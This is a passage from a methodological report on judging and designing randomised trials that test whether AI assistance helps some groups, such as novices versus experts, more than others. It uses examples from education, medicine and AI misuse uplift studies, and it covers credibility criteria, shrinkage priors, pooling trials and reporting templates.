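| What is the interaction p-value? | Above 0.05 | Above 0.01, up to 0.05, or no test available | Above 0.005, up to 0.01 | 0.005 or less |
| Did they test few modifiers? | No, for example more than 10 | 4 to 10, or number not stated | 3 or fewer, but no protocol | 3 or fewer in a protocol, or a correction for the number |
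| Did they avoid arbitrary cut points? | They chose the cut point that fitted best | Cut point of unclear origin | Cut point chosen in advance | They used the full range of values |

The predicted direction of a difference matters because a researcher who only plans to "look at sex" can explain either result afterwards. In the first large trial of aspirin for patients with transient ischaemic attacks, aspirin appeared to prevent strokes in men but not in women. The investigators had not predicted this difference, and later studies did not confirm it, but for many years doctors withheld aspirin from women because of it.

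A claimed difference is less credible when researchers tested many modifiers, for the reasons given in the section on chance. Researchers in a trial of carotid artery surgery tested more than 20 baseline factors and reported that patients on low-dose aspirin benefited less. When a later trial randomised the dose, patients on the low dose did better.

The fifth question applies only to continuous characteristics. In one breast cancer trial, the investigators divided patients at the 75th percentile of a genetic score because that cutoff produced the largest difference. Even then, the interaction p-value was 0.17.

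### From answers to a rating

The weakest answers largely determine the overall rating.

| Pattern of answers | Usual rating |
|---|---|
| Every answer reduces credibility or is unclear | Very low |
| Two or more definitely reduce it | Low at most |
| One definitely reduces it, or two probably do | Moderate at most |
| None reduces it | High |

The four ratings correspond roughly to less than 25%, 25–50%, 50–75% and more than 75% confidence that the difference is real. The advice is to use the trial's overall effect for every subgroup if the rating is one of the two lower ones, and each subgroup's own estimate if it is one of the two higher ones.

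A very small p-value is not enough on its own for a high credibility rating. In a trial of tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, injured patients benefited if they received it within three hours, but later treatment seemed to increase deaths from bleeding. The interaction p-value was below 0.0001, but Schandelmaier and colleagues rated the claim's credibility as moderate because they found no earlier trial or cohort study with the same pattern.

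The boundaries are partly a matter of judgement. The experts disagreed about which p-value thresholds to use, and whether to use any, before they compromised on 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005. When Schandelmaier and colleagues published the tool, they had not yet measured whether different raters give the same claim the same rating. They also doubted that there would ever be enough replications to check whether highly rated claims are true more often, so the percentages were uncalibrated judgements.

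Sun, Briel and colleagues (2012) checked 64 published subgroup claims from medical trials against an older list of ten criteria, several of which ICEMAN shares. Fifty-four claims met four or fewer criteria, and researchers had correctly predicted the direction of the effect in only four of the 64. The 17 claims in ICEMAN's user tests aren't a fair comparison, because the developers picked them to range from very low to high credibility.

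### Three other guidelines

The European Medicines Agency's 2019 guideline on subgroups is for companies seeking approval for a drug and for the regulators who assess their trials. When planning a trial, companies should discuss which characteristics could plausibly change the drug's effect. The guideline also covers the error of assuming that a drug works for everyone when it doesn't, which ICEMAN largely leaves aside. A regulator may therefore investigate a subgroup even if nobody has claimed a difference.

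The PATH statement on predicting how treatment effects vary (Kent and colleagues, 2020) recommends combining baseline characteristics into a single prediction of each patient's risk, then reporting the treatment's absolute and relative effects at different levels of risk. This replaces many possible modifiers with one, and a larger absolute benefit among high-risk patients counts as useful even if the relative benefit is the same for everyone. In an AI trial, the equivalent of risk would be predicted performance without AI. Kent and colleagues prefer a prediction model from outside the trial or, failing that, one fitted to both arms together without using treatment assignment. Either choice avoids the bias from fitting the model to the control arm alone.

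*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is the only one of the three written for AI trials. It recommends that researchers:

- name the subgroups in advance and measure expertise and AI literacy before randomisation;
- randomise within levels of those characteristics if the trial has fewer than 500 people;
- use interaction terms instead of separate tests in each subgroup;
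- say so explicitly if the trial has too little power for the subgroup analysis.

The 2026 guidelines set a threshold of 0.005 for novel causal claims, which matches ICEMAN's top band but is applied differently. A p-value of 0.03 counts against a claim under ICEMAN, but good answers to the other questions can still raise the rating to moderate or higher. Under the 2026 guidelines, a novel claim with that p-value misses the threshold, though researchers would still report it as weaker evidence.

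The stricter threshold requires larger trials. The guidelines suggest planning for an average effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations (SD). With 80% power at the 0.005 level, a trial would need about 330 to 590 people to detect that effect, and about 1,330 to 2,370 to detect an interaction of the same size.

The guidelines include "AI usage patterns" among the subgroups that researchers might specify, which may conflict with ICEMAN. Grouping participants by their usage before the trial would be legitimate, but usage during the trial is an improper subgroup in Yusuf and colleagues' sense, and specifying it in advance doesn't remove the bias. The guidelines are also untested, and the workshop paper that presents them calls for expert review and pilot testing before anyone uses them to design or judge studies.

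### Rating the narrower education gap

Cruces and colleagues claim that AI helped less educated people more on a business task. This claim is a good test case for ICEMAN because the researchers designed their trial around that comparison. Participants reported their education before randomisation, so ICEMAN can be applied.

**Direction.** The trial's registration, *Does large language model technology really equalize low- and high-skill workers?* (Cruces and colleagues, 2026), gives expected gains of 0.8 SD for low-skilled people and 0.3 SD for high-skilled people, based on a pilot. Both groups gained more than expected, but low-skilled people gained the most, as predicted, and the difference of 0.41 SD was close to the expected 0.5. These predictions appear in the February 2026 version of the registration, which was written after the fieldwork. If the first version, registered on 28 August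 2025 before fieldwork began, contains the same figures, the answer is "definitely yes"; otherwise, "probably yes" is safer.

**Earlier evidence.** Most earlier trials found larger gains for weaker performers, but they grouped people by performance or experience rather than education. Some studies of entrepreneurs, debaters and programmers found the opposite. Cruces and colleagues believe theirs is the first study to compare education groups directly in this way. A rating of "some support" seems fair, though a stricter rater might call the evidence unclear.

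**Interaction test.** The difference of 0.408 SD has a standard error of 0.122, which gives a p-value of about 0.0008. The researchers planned for about 600 participants and recruited 1,174. Their registration allowed for a larger sample but set no stopping rule, and recruiting until a result is significant produces more false positives. Nothing suggests that they did this. Even if they had looked at the data five times, a Bonferroni correction would raise the p-value only to 0.004, which is still in the best band.

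**Number of modifiers.** Education is the only modifier in the registered design, so the answer is "definitely yes".

**Cut point.** The researchers divided participants at the halfway point of a post-school degree. They report fixing this definition in advance, though the public registration page refers only to "educational attainment". The result held when they moved the cut point to any post-school study or to a completed degree, and when they left out everyone with an unfinished degree. The rating for this criterion is "probably yes".

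No answer reduces credibility, so the claim rates high. With the stricter view of earlier evidence, it would fall somewhere between moderate and high.

The rating applies to only one outcome. Immediately after the task, all participants answered questions about it without AI. Among less educated participants, those who had used AI scored 0.171 SD higher than those who hadn't. Among more educated participants, the difference was 0.071 SD. The interaction p-value was 0.398, so a claim that the gap between education groups stays narrower when people stop using AI would rate moderate at most, even though it comes from the same trial, participants and registration.

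### Rating the larger gain for experts

In OpenAI's 2024 study, GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and students' by 0.25. OpenAI did not claim that the effect differed between the groups, but readers who see the two numbers together may well conclude that it did.

OpenAI recruited both groups to learn how the effect might vary with expertise, but its account of the design doesn't predict which group would gain more, so the answer on prediction is "unclear". The answer on earlier evidence is also "unclear", because OpenAI knew of only one study that had compared a language model with existing sources of information, and that study had found no benefit from the model.

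The interaction is the weakest point because, as an earlier section showed, the difference of 0.63 points was almost certainly not statistically significant. If scores within each cell had an SD of 1.5 points, for example, the p-value would be about 0.29.

The number of tests is harder to judge. Expertise is a single modifier, but OpenAI measured five outcomes on each of five tasks, and Schandelmaier and colleagues advise raters to consider multiple outcomes too. Completeness also rose more among experts, but this adds little evidence because both scores came from the same people's answers. The question about cut points doesn't apply because OpenAI recruited the two groups separately.

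| Question | Education gap in Argentina | Experts and students with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction predicted | Probably or definitely yes | Unclear |
| Earlier evidence | Some support | Little or unclear |
| Interaction test | p ≈ 0.0008 | p almost certainly above 0.05 |
| Few modifiers tested | Definitely yes | Unclear, because of the many outcomes |
| Cut points | Probably yes | Not applicable |
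| Overall | High | Very low |

A rater who counted only the single modifier might choose "low" instead. Neither rating reflects the most serious problem: the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. None of the five questions covers whether both subgroups received the same treatment, so a rater would have to raise this under the optional heading for other considerations.

The manual's explanation of "very low", that there is very likely no difference, goes too far here because most real differences would get the same rating in a trial with 25 people per cell. It may suit medicine, where Schandelmaier and colleagues think only a minority of claimed differences are real.

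### What ICEMAN misses in AI trials

Users of ICEMAN must name an effect measure, and according to the manual, the rating may depend on which one they choose. In one diabetes trial, a lifestyle programme reduced risk by a similar proportion in every risk group but prevented far more cases among high-risk people. ICEMAN has no question on whether a claim holds when the scale changes, and this omission matters more for a rubric score than for a count of deaths. Raters of AI trials could ask whether the difference holds on every reasonable scale. Cruces and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind. An independent researcher, who didn't know participants' arms or education, had an AI model compare answers in pairs and converted the results into chess-style ratings. The education gap narrowed on that scale too.

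The list also omits floor and ceiling effects. In the Argentine trial, about 21% of more educated participants with AI scored in the top category (9.75 to 10 out of 10), compared with about 13% of less educated participants with AI. The ceiling may therefore have hidden more of the more educated group's gain. But it would explain the whole difference between the groups' gains only if it hid an average of nearly 2 SD for each top scorer in the more educated group and nothing for those in the less educated group, which is hard to believe.

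ICEMAN also has no check on how well a baseline test measures skill. Errors in the modifier shrink real differences, so a true claim can get a low rating if the test is poor, although the manual mentions an argument that interaction tests are often robust to such errors. Groups based on predicted performance are a worse problem. Even if the researchers used the control arm's final scores to make the predictions, a rater could easily accept the groups because the inputs, such as age and education, all date from before randomisation.

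The question about earlier evidence needs the most adjustment because an AI assistant, unlike a drug such as aspirin, may improve greatly between two trials. In Benzell and Myers's model, the group that gains more can change as the AI improves, so two trials with opposite results may both be right. Cruces and colleagues warn that the pattern they found with GPT-4.1 could weaken or reverse with more capable models. An earlier trial should count as strong support only if its AI was similarly capable relative to its participants, for example better than most novices and worse than most experts when working alone. The high rating for the education gap likewise applies only to that assistant and kind of task, and will become less informative as models change.

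### Credibility and precaution

The main objection to using such criteria in misuse research is that they suit decisions about treatment, where a false claim may deny patients a useful drug or give them a useless one. For a developer looking for early signs of danger, missing a real difference is worse than claiming a false one. If GPT-4 had really helped experts by half an SD more than students, a trial the size of OpenAI's would still have had about a 76% chance of producing an interaction p-value above 0.05, which is ICEMAN's worst answer, and only a 6% chance of producing one low enough for its best answer. The 2026 guidelines instead put more weight on avoiding false positives, and justify their strict threshold partly by the bad precedent these would set.

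But credibility and precaution are separate judgements. A rating expresses how likely a difference is to be real, while the decision about what to do also depends on how harmful each mistake would be. Under ICEMAN's advice, readers switch from the overall estimate to separate estimates at about 50% confidence, which is the right point only if the two mistakes are equally harmful. In the earlier example, where missing a real difference is nine times as bad as acting on a false one, the threshold falls to 10%, so a claim with 20% confidence would rate "very low" and still justify precautions. Relaxing the criteria would only make it harder to tell how strong the evidence is.

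A low credibility rating for the difference also doesn't show that expert use of the model is safe. Following ICEMAN's advice in OpenAI's case would mean using the overall gain of about 0.57 points for both groups, which lowers the estimate for experts but raises it for students. Judging whether experts gain enough to worry about requires the confidence interval for their own gain. The comparison with students matters mainly for decisions that treat the groups differently, such as whether to give verified scientists a less restricted model.

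I find the reply convincing in principle, but it depends on someone making the second judgement, and a developer could quote a "very low" rating without making it. One protection is for the developer to commit to a response before seeing the data. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard under which developers state what results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. The standard is mainly for tests of models working alone, but the same commitment would suit an uplift trial. For example, a developer could promise to add safeguards unless the trial rules out a gain above a stated size among experts.

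Developers who add safeguards because of weak evidence should still describe the evidence as weak. Otherwise, researchers may take the safeguards as a sign that the difference was real and count it as earlier evidence when they rate the next claim.

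## Designing and combining trials to test a named difference

Researchers who want to claim that AI helps one group far more than another need to plan the trial around that comparison. Most plan around the average gain and compare groups afterwards, so they have too few people for the comparison. A well-planned trial may still be too small, so researchers also need ways to discount noisy estimates and to combine several trials.

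### Recruiting and randomising within groups

To test whether AI helps novices far more than experienced people, researchers should define both groups before recruiting, recruit equal numbers, and randomise separately within each. Defining the groups by clear differences in background avoids many of the errors that come from splitting people by a short test, because few people with five years of paid work in a field are novices. The claim then covers only the two groups recruited, not people in between.

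Randomising within groups matters most when a group is small. If researchers tossed a coin for each of 16 experts, there would be about an 8% chance that one arm got four or fewer of them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends randomising in blocks in small trials. With blocks of four, two of every four novices who enrol get AI.

Quotas can also rule out a rival explanation, such as novices gaining more because they are more used to chatbots. If researchers recruit regular chatbot users as half of each group, familiarity can't account for the difference between the groups. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested other ways to handle differences in AI skill, including introductory training and screening at recruitment.

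Recruiting equal numbers of novices and experienced people distorts the overall average. If novices gain 35 points and experienced people gain 15, the trial average is 25. In a workforce that is 90% novices, the average would be 33, so researchers should reweight the trial average before applying it elsewhere.

### One difference on one scale

Before the trial, researchers should register one outcome, one scale and the group they expect to gain more. If they predict that this group will gain "far more", they should define the phrase with a number, such as at least 10 percentage points. Otherwise they could apply it to any significant difference.

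The threshold that a difference must exceed affects how many people a trial needs. Suppose AI raises success from 20% to 55% among novices and from 50% to 65% among experienced people, so that the true gain is 20 points larger for novices. A trial would need about 700 people for an 80% chance of showing that the difference is above zero, and about 2,800 for the same chance of showing that it is above 10 points.

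Both groups also need the same AI model, instructions and time limit. Otherwise, the comparison has the same flaw as OpenAI's 2024 study, in which experts and students used different versions of GPT-4.

### Tasks that suit both groups

A pilot study should check whether novices without AI score near the floor and whether experienced people with AI score near the ceiling, since these groups are the most likely to do so. If no single task suits both groups, researchers can give everyone the same set of tasks, ranging from easy to hard.

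Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recommend choosing a task that few or no controls can complete. They ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had no laboratory experience. Four of the five people with ChatGPT o1 and three of the five controls completed a routine three-day procedure within two attempts. The researchers concluded that the task was too easy to reveal uplift.

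Their advice makes sense for a trial of novices alone. If none of the five controls had succeeded, four successes with AI would have given a p-value of about 0.05, whereas the actual result gives 1. But the advice doesn't suit a comparison with experts. If 80% of experts could do the task unaided, AI could raise their success rate by at most 20 percentage points, while novices starting from zero could gain 100.

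### Getting more information from each person

Recording a graded score instead of success or failure is often the easiest way to improve a trial. If scores follow a bell curve and AI raises them slightly, a trial that records only whether people reach a threshold needs about 1.57 times as many people as one that uses the scores when half would reach the threshold without AI. It needs about 2.9 times as many when only a tenth would. Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest dividing a long task into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one, so that an early mistake doesn't prevent researchers from measuring later performance.

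Several tasks per person help too. Scores within a group vary for two reasons: some people are consistently better than others, and the same person does better on some tasks than on others. If the variances from these two sources are σ_P² and σ_T², the variance of a person's average over m tasks is

σ_P² + σ_T²/m

Adding tasks shrinks only the second term. When m reaches σ_T²/σ_P², the two terms are equal, so adding more tasks could at most halve the remaining variance. After that point, researchers usually need more people.

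The table assumes that lasting differences between people make up 30% of the variance on a single task, so the two terms are equal after two or three tasks. The last column is for 160 people in four equal cells and is given in standard deviations (SD) of a single-task score.

| Design | Variance, compared with one task | Smallest difference in gain detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 task | 100% | 0.89 SD |
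| 2 tasks | 65% | 0.71 SD |
| 4 tasks | 48% | 0.61 SD |
| 16 tasks | 34% | 0.52 SD |
| Unlimited tasks | 30% | 0.49 SD |
| 4 tasks and a good baseline test | 33% | 0.50 SD |

The baseline test in the last row explains half of the lasting differences between people. Adjusting for it reduces σ_P², which extra tasks cannot do, so four tasks with a good baseline test do slightly better than 16 tasks without one. But the test has to resemble the main task. In the consulting experiment, the assessment task barely predicted scores on the main task. Adjusting for it would remove only about 3% of the variance if scores on the two tasks were equally spread.

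Cost also affects the best number of tasks. For a fixed budget, it is

m = √( (cost of recruiting a person / cost of one task) × σ_T²/σ_P² )

If recruiting someone costs as much as ten tasks, the best number in this example is about five.

Researchers can reduce the sample size more by randomising AI access for each task instead of each person, as METR did. Each participant then works both with and without AI, so her general skill cancels out when her gain is calculated. If individual gains within each group have an SD of 0.3 and everyone does four tasks, this design needs about 40% as many people. It is unsuitable if people learn something with AI that helps them on later tasks without it, as they probably would during weeks of laboratory work.

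Adding participants to a trial doesn't make up for testing too few kinds of task. If novices gain 30 points more than experts on one task but no more than experts on another, a large trial of only the first task would give a precise estimate that is wrong for the second.

### Shrinking a large estimate

Suppose a trial the size of the invented one finds that novices gained 30 percentage points more than experienced people, with a standard error of 13.8 points. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but significant results from trials this small usually overestimate the true difference. Shrinkage gives a more realistic estimate by combining the result with a prior, a statement of how likely differences of various sizes are, made before seeing the data.

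If the prior is a bell curve centred on zero with an SD of τ, and the trial finds a difference of d, then

Shrunken difference = d × τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Posterior SD = √( τ² × SE² / (τ² + SE²) )

The posterior SD measures the uncertainty that remains. With a prior SD of 10 points, or 0.10, the calculation is

0.30 × 0.0100 / (0.0100 + 0.0190) = 0.10

√( 0.0100 × 0.0190 / 0.0290 ) = 0.08

The estimated difference in gain between novices and experienced people falls from 30 points to about 10, with a 95% interval from −6 to 26. The probability that novices gain more is about 90%, but the probability that they gain at least 10 points more is only about 50%. If the average gain was 20 points, the measured gains of 35 points for novices and 5 for experienced people would become about 25 and 15. Someone reporting the raw figures might have written that AI hardly helps experienced people.

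A larger trial shrinks less because its standard error is smaller. With 2,400 people, the same 30-point difference would become about 27.

*Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* compared shrunken and raw subgroup estimates in simulated medical trials. The shrunken estimates had a smaller average squared error in every scenario, and they were better at identifying a subgroup that the treatment didn't help. Shrinkage adds some bias, because it also pulls a group that really is different towards the others.

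### Where the prior comes from

The answer in a small trial depends heavily on the prior. The table shows what happens to the 30-point difference under four of them.

| Prior SD | Shrunken difference | Posterior SD | Probability that novices gain more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 3 points | 5 points | 77% |
| 10 points | 10 points | 8 points | 90% |
| 20 points | 20 points | 11 points | 96% |
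| 40 points | 27 points | 13 points | 98% |

A prior SD of 10 points means the researchers are 95% sure the true difference is under 20 points. It gives a difference of 40 points or more a probability below one in 10,000. This prior therefore almost rules out in advance one version of the claim, that novices gain 40 points and experienced people gain nothing.

A more flexible approach treats the prior SD as uncertain too, and ties its likely size to the average gain researchers expected when planning the trial. Priors of this kind performed well in the simulations of medical trials. The same article discusses two versions. For a planned gain of 20 points, the first implies a typical difference between groups of about 5 points, with a 5% chance of a difference above 31, and would shrink the 30-point result to about 13 points. The second implies a typical difference of about 10 points, with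 a 5% chance of one above 62, and would shrink the result to about 19.

Past trials seem a better source than judgement. Panaro, Röver and Friede (2026), in *Empirical prior distributions for treatment-by-subgroup interaction heterogeneity in random-effects meta-analysis*, used 3,062 medical meta-analyses that compared two subgroups to estimate how much the difference in treatment effect between subgroups varies from trial to trial. For differences in percentage points, their prior puts the typical SD of this variation at about 3 points, but it is based on only 44 of the meta-analyses.

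These figures can't justify a prior SD of 10 points for a first trial, because they measure how much a difference varies between trials, not how large it is. If every trial of a drug found that women gained 30 points more than men, that variation would be zero.

Informative priors are useful once earlier trials exist. Suppose a meta-analysis of AI trials found that novices gain 10 points more, with a standard error of 4, and that the true difference varies between trials with an SD of 5. The prior for the next trial would be centred on 10, with an SD of √(4² + 5²), or 6.4. A new estimate of 30 points would shrink to between 13 and 14.

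Medical figures may not apply to AI assistance. Panaro and colleagues suggest that differences between subgroups vary little because many features of a trial change the effect equally in both subgroups, which leaves the difference unchanged. A better AI model may change the effect more in one subgroup than in the other. In the earlier example where people submit the better of their own work and the AI's, improving the AI from level 60 to level 90 widens the difference in gain between the weakest and strongest person from 40 points to 60. Differences between subgroups could therefore be larger and less stable in AI trials than in drug trials.

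There is no comparable collection of AI trials yet, since few report an interaction estimate and its standard error. Until there is, researchers should choose a main prior before the trial and also show the result under wider and narrower priors, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

### Combining trials

Fifteen trials of 160 people contain as many people as one trial of 2,400. To combine them, researchers estimate the difference in gain within each trial, then average the estimates, giving more weight to precise ones:

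Pooled difference = Σ wⱼdⱼ / Σ wⱼ, where wⱼ = 1/SEⱼ²

If 15 trials each have a standard error of 13.8 points and the true difference is the same in all of them, the pooled estimate has a standard error of 3.6 points. That is small enough to detect a 10-point difference with 80% power.

If the true difference depends on the task or the AI model, several trials can estimate the average difference across settings more precisely than one large trial. For example, if the difference varies between settings with an SD of 15 points, the standard error of that estimate would be about 5 points for the fifteen trials combined and about 15 for the single large trial.

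Estimating the difference within each trial is essential. Consider two invented trials with 100 people each, half of them with AI.

| | Novices | Experienced | Gain of both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A, newer AI | 80 | 20 | 30 points |
| Trial B, older AI | 20 | 80 | 10 points |

In each trial, novices and experienced people gained the same amount. But averaging the gains across trials gives 26 points for the 100 novices and 14 for the 100 experienced people. This false difference of 12 points arises because most of the novices used the newer AI. *Examining covariate-specific treatment effects in individual participant data meta-analysis* describes this bias as trial-level confounding. Having every participant's data doesn't prevent it, because the analysis can still mix comparisons within trials with comparisons between them.

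In *Meta-analytical methods to identify who benefits most from treatments*, Fisher, Carpenter and colleagues (2017) reanalysed trials of a programme that sent stroke patients home early with support. They asked whether having a carer changed how much the programme shortened patients' hospital stays.

| Comparison | Result for patients with a carer | p |
|---|---|---|
| Between trials with more and fewer carers | Smaller benefit | Below 0.001 |
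| Between all patients with and without carers, pooled by group | 2.2 days less benefit | 0.39 |
| Within each trial, then pooled | 6.6 days more benefit | 0.077 |

The first and last comparisons point in opposite directions. Fisher and colleagues call the three approaches "daft", "deluded" and "deft". When they reanalysed 31 published interactions, 16% were significant with the pooled-by-group approach and 6% with the within-trial approach. The extra significant results may reflect bias, the greater power that comes from using more information, or both.

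*Combining treatment effects from mixed populations in meta-analysis*, a review, calls the within-trial approach the gold standard but notes that it can't use trials in which the interaction can't be estimated. The Active Site trial, for example, couldn't contribute to a within-trial comparison of novices and experts. Averaging interactions also doesn't estimate how much each group gained. Godolphin, White and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating interactions and subgroup‐specific treatment effects in meta‐analysis without aggregation bias*, provide a way to estimate those gains that stays consistent with the within-trial differences.

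When only a few trials exist, the prior for variation between them can determine the result. In six trials of intravenous iron for heart failure, with 7,175 patients, the treatment appeared to help women less than men. Panaro and colleagues repeated the analysis with the four largest trials. The 95% interval for the ratio of the effects in women and men was 0.95 to 1.84 with a common general-purpose prior, but 1.09 to 1.66 with their own narrower prior, so only the first interval included 1, meaning no difference. Researchers pooling AI trials should be wary of borrowing the narrower prior, for the reasons already given.

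### Common measures and records

Researchers can pool trials only if "novice" and "success" mean similar things in each. One trial might define novices by their coursework and another by their hours in a laboratory. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees proposed shared task libraries, which several organisations could build together, and clearer conventions for what control arms may use. Giving the same short skill test in every trial would also let researchers compare participants directly.

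Trials also need a record of the AI version used. One interviewee said that during the planning of a cybersecurity study, a public model began refusing more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. The interviewees wanted developers to provide fixed versions for the length of a study.

| What each trial should record | What it allows |
|---|---|
| A common skill test and prior AI use, both before randomisation | The same groups in every trial |
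| Results on some shared tasks, including partial progress | Gains on a common scale |
| The AI's exact version and settings, and its score working alone | Comparison of the AI's level with the participants' |
| What the control arm could use | A clear meaning for "without AI" |
| Logs of how people used the AI | Possible explanations for the gains |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers publish anonymised data for each participant. Security or commercial secrecy may prevent this in misuse research, and three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were not expected to be published. A team that cannot publish participant data could still release the gain in each subgroup with its standard error. Fisher and colleagues point out that these summaries are enough for a within-trial analysis.

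### The case for descriptive studies

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that researchers should not use formal hypothesis tests to study uplift, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and outcomes are too hard to measure. They would rather record which mistakes people make at each stage and how they use the AI, and they consider these observations as important as the success rates. They aim to learn how uplift works, not to show that it occurs in one population and not in another.

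While designing their pilot, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and speech, and it repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. People using the later text version said its long answers slowed them down. Success rates alone would not have shown either problem. The first problem also suggested a possible safeguard, which is for models to refuse to give specific instructions for operating certain equipment.

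Descriptive studies can also answer some questions about misuse. If a task is known to be impossible for novices working alone, a single novice who completes it with AI shows that the AI can make the difference. As a rule of thumb for such studies, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that if a determined person would have a 1% chance of giving up on the AI after each failure, the AI group should have at least 100 people, so that it might reveal uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including such a case, and a 95% chance requires about 300 people.

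The claim that AI helps one group far more is different because it concerns how often outcomes occur in each group. If four of five novices misread the AI's advice and only two of five experts do, the contrast may be chance, however carefully an observer describes it. Large differences in aptitude and motivation make this problem worse, which is a reason to recruit more people rather than to stop counting. Observation is more useful for finding out why a difference might exist and for designing the trial that tests it. Romero-Severson and colleagues themselves favour large studies, possibly run by a consortium, as a basis for later tests of AI models.

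### An adequately stated claim

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for reporting results that requires the population, task, type of AI access, comparison, outcome, study period, estimated effect with its interval, and a statement of where the result may not apply. A claim about two groups also needs each group's gain and the difference between them.

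Suppose researchers run the trial of 2,800 people described earlier, with bookkeeping as the task, and obtain the success rates they expected. They could write:

> We randomly assigned 1,400 people with no bookkeeping experience and 1,400 with at least five years' experience to prepare a set of accounts in one two-hour session with internet access, either with or without a fixed version of an AI assistant. AI raised the share of correct accounts from 20% to 55% among novices (a gain of 35 points, 95% confidence interval 30 to 40) and from 50% to 65% among experienced people (15 points, 10 to 20). Novices gained 20 points more (13 to 27), which exceeds the 10-point difference we registered in advance as "far more". This was our only primary comparison. We did not randomise experience, so something else that differs between the groups may explain the larger gain. The result may not hold for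 other tasks or AI models.

Novices also gained more on the other usual scales, including the ratio of success rates (2.75 against 1.3). A prior SD of 10 points shrinks the difference only from 20 points to about 18 (95% interval 11 to 24), so it still exceeds the registered 10 points.

The 160-person trial with a 30-point difference supports a much weaker statement. The researchers could report the difference with its 95% confidence interval of 3 to 57 points, add that their best estimate after shrinkage is about 10 points, and say that a larger trial is needed to establish whether novices gain far more.
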